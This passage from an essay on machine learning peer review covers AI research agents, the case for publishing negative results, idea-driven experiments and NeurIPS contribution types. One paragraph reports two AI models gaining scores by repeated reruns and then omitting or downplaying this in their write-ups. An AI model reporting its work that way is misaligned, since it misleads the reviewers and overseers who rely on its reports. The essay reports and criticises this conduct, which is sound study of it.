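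In an analysis of ten of the agents, 82.7 per cent of the successes came from generic engineering, such as turning the problem into a standard prediction task, tuning settings or enlarging the model. Only 8.3 per cent came from an alternative method based on knowledge of the subject.

These figures are only a rough guide to what the agents could do. The agents could submit repeatedly and see their exact test scores, which may have inflated the results. But the rule for clearly beating a paper is impossible to meet on some problems. If the published accuracy is 95 per cent, for example, an agent would need 104.5 per cent. The agents also had to improve only the paper's main measure, while its authors may have cared about several. Even so, the agents could often reach a journal paper's headline score in an afternoon.

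Agents do better still on a task that consists almost entirely of tuning. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 AI models tried to train a small language model to a fixed level of error in as few steps as possible. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best recipe people had proposed needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, which closed 82 per cent of the gap. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The LessWrong post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports a similar pattern in a contest to train a CIFAR-10 model quickly, where two earlier AI models gained mostly by cutting the number of passes through the data from 10.5 to between 9 and 9.75.

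They did much worse when asked to invent a technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), by Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a technique for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. Judged generously, Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain, or 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

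Both models nevertheless reported better scores, which they got by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol left them out. A reviewer who saw only the write-ups could have mistaken a chance result for a discovery.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a task with no score to raise. They gave the agents the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and computing time for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets,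 found no effect and presented this as a finding. They also stopped work on both papers with less than half of each $3,000 budget spent.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were only two of them, though a second AI model made much the same mistakes on one of the questions. Newer models may do better. These results are also compatible with AI contributing a lot to progress, as METR's estimate suggests it does. Much progress may come from the patient engineering that agents already do well.

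A gain in accuracy is just as useful to a user if an agent found it, but it is weaker evidence that the paper contains a useful idea. Suppose half of all submissions contain a useful idea, and that 60 per cent of those set a record, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. A paper that sets a record then has an 86 per cent chance of containing a useful idea. Now suppose agents raise the two rates to 70 and 50 per cent. The chance falls to 58 per cent, not much higher than the 50 per cent before the reviewer looked at the score.

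### The case for publishing failures

Karl and colleagues want conferences to accept some papers whose methods don't outperform existing ones. They disclose that they have had some papers rejected for uncompetitive results, but say this isn't their motive.

The null hypothesis is the default assumption that an experiment is designed to overturn. In machine learning, it is usually that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. A positive result rejects this assumption, and a negative result fails to reject it.

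They distinguish negative results about new methods from those about existing ones. A new method may fail to beat the state of the art, while an established method may turn out to be worse than people believed when a replication fails or someone finds a particular weakness. Negative results about existing methods are easier to publish, and some have been very influential. In 1994, for example, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied why networks that read sequences have trouble learning connections between distant items. The signal used to adjust the network fades as it passes back through many steps. Three years later, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to overcome this problem.

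The weakness of this definition is that any experiment too small to detect an improvement will fail to reject the null hypothesis, so a careless researcher can easily produce negative results. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did this. Suppose a new method scores 0.1 points below the old one. If the margin of error is 0.3 points either way, the experiment has ruled out any gain above 0.2 points. If the margin is 3 points, the experiment has shown very little, because the new method could still be almost 3 points better.

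Karl and colleagues want special issues, workshops or conference tracks for negative results, and similar venues within subfields such as forecasting, so that researchers have more than one chance a year to publish them. They also want funding and places to publish for replication studies. They think researchers should feel free to describe what didn't work in ordinary papers, but reviewers shouldn't give extra credit for it, because researchers might then invent failures. They want contest winners to describe their failed attempts too, which wouldn't put publication at risk because the contest has already promised to publish their papers. They also want lecturers to teach important failures.

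The other two proposals concern peer review. The more ambitious one would split it into two stages. Authors would first submit a short paper with the idea and experimental design but no results, and reviewers would decide whether the question and plan were good. The authors would then add the results, and reviewers would check the finished paper for soundness and quality. In the first stage, reviewers couldn't use the results table as a shortcut or decide in hindsight that the outcome was obvious.

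This would address the problem more directly than advice to ignore the score. But it would give reviewers two rounds of work, and authors might run the experiments before writing the plan. The results could also still influence the decision at the second stage unless the conference promised to accept any paper that had carried out its plan properly. Instead of such a promise, Karl and colleagues make the more modest suggestion that authors explain in advance why a negative result is useful, or have a right to protest if they think reviewers gave it too much weight.

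Their last proposal gives reviewers specific criteria. Any paper needs a careful experiment and usable code, but code matters more for a surprising failure, because readers will suspect a bug. If a new method fails, the failure should be surprising, and the authors should explain it. If they can't, they should offer a plausible reason and say how others might test it. If an established method fails, they should also consider whether people rely on it where the failure could do harm.

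Karl and colleagues answer four objections:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| Negative results would lower the quality of published research | Winning papers are probably more useful on average, but reviewers can still select the best of the others, which should remain a minority |
| A failure in one setting has little value and may come from poor tuning or a bug | Small gains can come from lucky settings or chosen datasets, so both kinds of paper need careful experiments |
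| Authors would find a new proxy to exploit, such as fashionable topics | Such proxies already exist, and performance is only the most prominent |
| Conferences would publish only certain kinds of negative result | They already publish only certain kinds of positive result |

The last two replies from Karl and colleagues are weak. They argue that the problem already exists, but it could still get worse. They also trust peer review to keep new proxies under control, although two committees at the same conference disagree on about a quarter of papers.

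### When a failure may only mean poor tuning

The reply about tuning also needs more support, because it is harder to show that a method can't work than that it can. Researchers need only one successful combination of settings to show that a method can work, but they would have to rule out every combination to show that it can't. A method with five settings and ten possible values for each has 100,000 combinations, so a team that tries 200 has covered 0.2 per cent.

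Agents in Prime Intellect's experiment sometimes rejected ideas too soon. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code, and weaker models often gave up on a whole family of ideas after one run. The most successful agents retried failed ideas whenever the rest of the recipe changed. Fable 5 found pairs of changes that worsened the result separately but improved it together. Prime Intellect concludes that a negative result in this contest applies only to the recipe used in that test.

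Authors can still make a limited claim. If at least 5 per cent of the combinations worked, 60 random tries would find one with a probability of 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. A team that fails 60 times can therefore say with some confidence that fewer than one combination in 20 works, provided that it searched a sensible range and could recognise a success. Other people learn from this that they won't get the method to work easily, which is often what they want to know, though they can't conclude that it is hopeless.

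The other difficulty is that far more ideas fail than succeed. Imagine 1,000 ideas of which 100 really are improvements. Bouthillier and colleagues' error rates for a single run of each method (10 per cent of false improvements accepted, 75 per cent of real ones missed) and for their recommended test (5 and 30 per cent) would then give:

| | Apparent wins | Wins that are real | Apparent failures | Failures that are really improvements |
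|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of each method | 115 | 22% | 885 | 8.5% |
| Recommended test | 115 | 61% | 885 | 3.4% |

By this count, a reported failure is much more likely to be correct than a reported win, but mainly because most ideas fail anyway. Before any test, a reader should give each idea a 10 per cent chance of working. A failure in a single run lowers this only to 8.5 per cent, so reading about it is almost a waste of time. A win under the recommended test raises it to 61 per cent. Publishing all 885 failures would also overload reviewers, who already struggle with the number of papers they get.

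A failure is more informative when people expected success. If experts had given an idea a 50 per cent chance of working, a failure under the recommended test would lower that chance to 24 per cent. People are also most likely to repeat a failure when the idea looks attractive. So Karl and colleagues are right that a failed new method should be published only if the failure is surprising. For the hundreds of unsurprising failures, a paragraph in an appendix or an entry in a searchable public record would be enough.

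### Judging an idea by what it predicts

*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) proposes judging a paper by whether its experiment gives a clear answer about an idea, whatever the model's rank. An idea here is a claim about how or why a system behaves as it does, including where the claim should hold and where it may fail. Researchers would work out the idea's "signature", a measurable pattern that should appear in a realistic model if the idea is right, and then design an experiment to detect it.

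Mixup, one of the paper's examples, is a technique for training networks on blends of two examples. A program might overlay a picture of a frog on a picture of a truck, with the frog at 70 per cent strength, and train the network to answer "70 per cent frog, 30 per cent truck". If x₁ is the frog picture, x₂ is the truck picture and λ is the frog's share, the blend is

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

The idea is that such training makes a network behave smoothly between examples. Its signature is that the network's score for "frog" should fall in roughly a straight line as the frog fades into the truck. To look for this, researchers can train one network normally and another with mixup, then show both of them a series of blends. The results might look like this:

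| Frog's share of the picture | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Frog" score, normal training | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| "Frog" score, mixup | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

The normally trained network's prediction switches abruptly from frog to truck, while the mixup network's changes gradually. This is weak evidence on its own, because the training directly rewarded gradual change. A second prediction is a stronger test, because the training doesn't explicitly reward it. If researchers deliberately mislabel some training pictures, the mixup network should memorise fewer of the wrong labels, since behaving smoothly should make isolated mistakes harder to memorise. If it memorised as many as the normally trained network, that would cast doubt on the idea, even if mixup had raised the benchmark score.

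This kind of experiment can take little compute, because a small network is enough if the pattern is visible there. Its failures are also easier to interpret. A missing pattern is evidence against a particular claim, whereas a new method scoring 87 instead of 88 could have a dozen causes.

Some critics worry that researchers will adjust a specially designed experiment until it confirms their favourite idea, which is harder to do with a public benchmark. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that these experiments can be just as rigorous if they use precise predictions and negative controls, which are cases where the pattern should not appear. These safeguards help less if authors choose the prediction after seeing the data. Diaz-Rodriguez also accepts rough patterns with some exceptions, which authors could use to explain away a failure. Karl and colleagues suggest reviewing the prediction before the results,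 which would prevent much of this.

Mixup and the paper's other real examples are well known, so they show that good work of this kind exists but not that conferences reject it. The paper's longest example, about whether language models stay closer to a topic when given a longer prompt, uses hypothetical results.

### The NeurIPS contribution types

NeurIPS has now created explicit places for some of this work. For the 2026 conference, authors in the main track had to choose one of five contribution types, which neither they nor the reviewers could change later. The review form is the same for all five, but reviewers apply the criteria differently. NeurIPS (2026), in *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*, illustrates each type with older papers:

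| Type | What reviewers look for | Example papers |
|---|---|---|
| General | The usual four criteria | *Segment Anything*, a model that outlines objects in pictures; *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, on training networks after removing many of their connections |
| Theory | Correct proofs and reasonable assumptions, with no need for experiments | *Neural Tangent Kernel*; *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* |
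| Use-Inspired | A real need outside the conference, with methods, data and measures that suit it | Papers on estimating the height of forests and on imitating a climate model |
| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea too broad for one paper to test fully | Papers on capsule networks and on stochastic variational inference |
| Negative Results | A surprising failure or limit that changes how people approach an important question | *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*; *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* |

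Researchers who submit Use-Inspired papers have to compare their method with whatever people in the field of application already use, even if it involves no machine learning. In return, reviewers should expect unusual datasets and accept them if they suit the purpose.

The last two types must meet a higher standard of significance and originality. The experiments in a Concept & Feasibility paper can't show everything the idea might achieve, so readers have to take part of its value on trust. NeurIPS therefore asks for an idea that could change how people solve an important class of problems, and still requires strong support for every claim the paper makes. A conference that accepts papers for their potential has to expect that many won't fulfil it. The 2017 paper on capsule networks, a new type of neural network, tested them mainly on variations of MNIST's handwritten digits and left most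 of their possible uses unexplored. Transformers, introduced the same year, became the dominant design instead.

Because failures are common, NeurIPS requires more of a Negative Results paper than an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped. The paper has to analyse the failure with proofs or careful experiments, and the failure has to contradict something that many people believe. The guidelines give an example that falls short: a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a straight line, can't reproduce a curved boundary. This is provable, clear and important, but everyone in the field already knows it. A failure to achieve something few people want isn't significant either. The paper doesn't have to offer a solution.

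*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* meets this standard. In 2016, many researchers thought neural networks did well on new data for the same reasons as older models, which either are too limited to memorise their training data or have explicit restraints that discourage it. In some of the paper's experiments, networks trained on pictures with random labels learned the labels almost perfectly, although there was no pattern to find. The networks were evidently able to memorise, so the usual explanation couldn't be right. The paper only speculated about the right one.

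The two examples of negative results also show how narrow the category is. One proves that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once, and the other overturns an accepted explanation. Neither presents a new method that lost to its rivals, which is the kind of paper that Karl and colleagues say has the most trouble. Few people hold beliefs about a new method, so its failure can contradict a popular belief only if the method was built on one. A sound paper about a less dramatic failure may do better under General, where reviewers can count insight into existing methods as original. Acceptance rates for the five types wouldn't show how fairly reviewers treat them, because the papers submitted under each type may differ in quality.

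### How to judge a paper that does not win

A reviewer with such a paper, at any conference, could work through these steps:

1. Write down the paper's main claim in one sentence. If the authors claim to beat the state of the art and the results don't show it, ask them to claim less before considering anything else.
2. Read the idea and the experimental design before the results, and estimate the chance of success. If you would have said 5 per cent, the failure has taught you little. If you would have said 50 per cent, keep reading.
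3. Check whether the experiment could have detected a useful gain. Look for the margin of error, the number of settings the authors tried for each method, and a sign that their code works, such as a baseline that reaches its published score.
4. Look for the reason the method lost. The best evidence is an experiment in which removing the suspected cause makes the method work.
5. If the paper offers an early idea instead of a failure, ask what pattern it predicts, whether the authors found it, and whether it disappeared where it should have.
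6. Name a group of people who would do something differently after reading the paper, such as abandoning a common assumption or trying the idea on a larger model. Then do the same for a paper in your batch that gained half a point, and recommend the one with the better answer.
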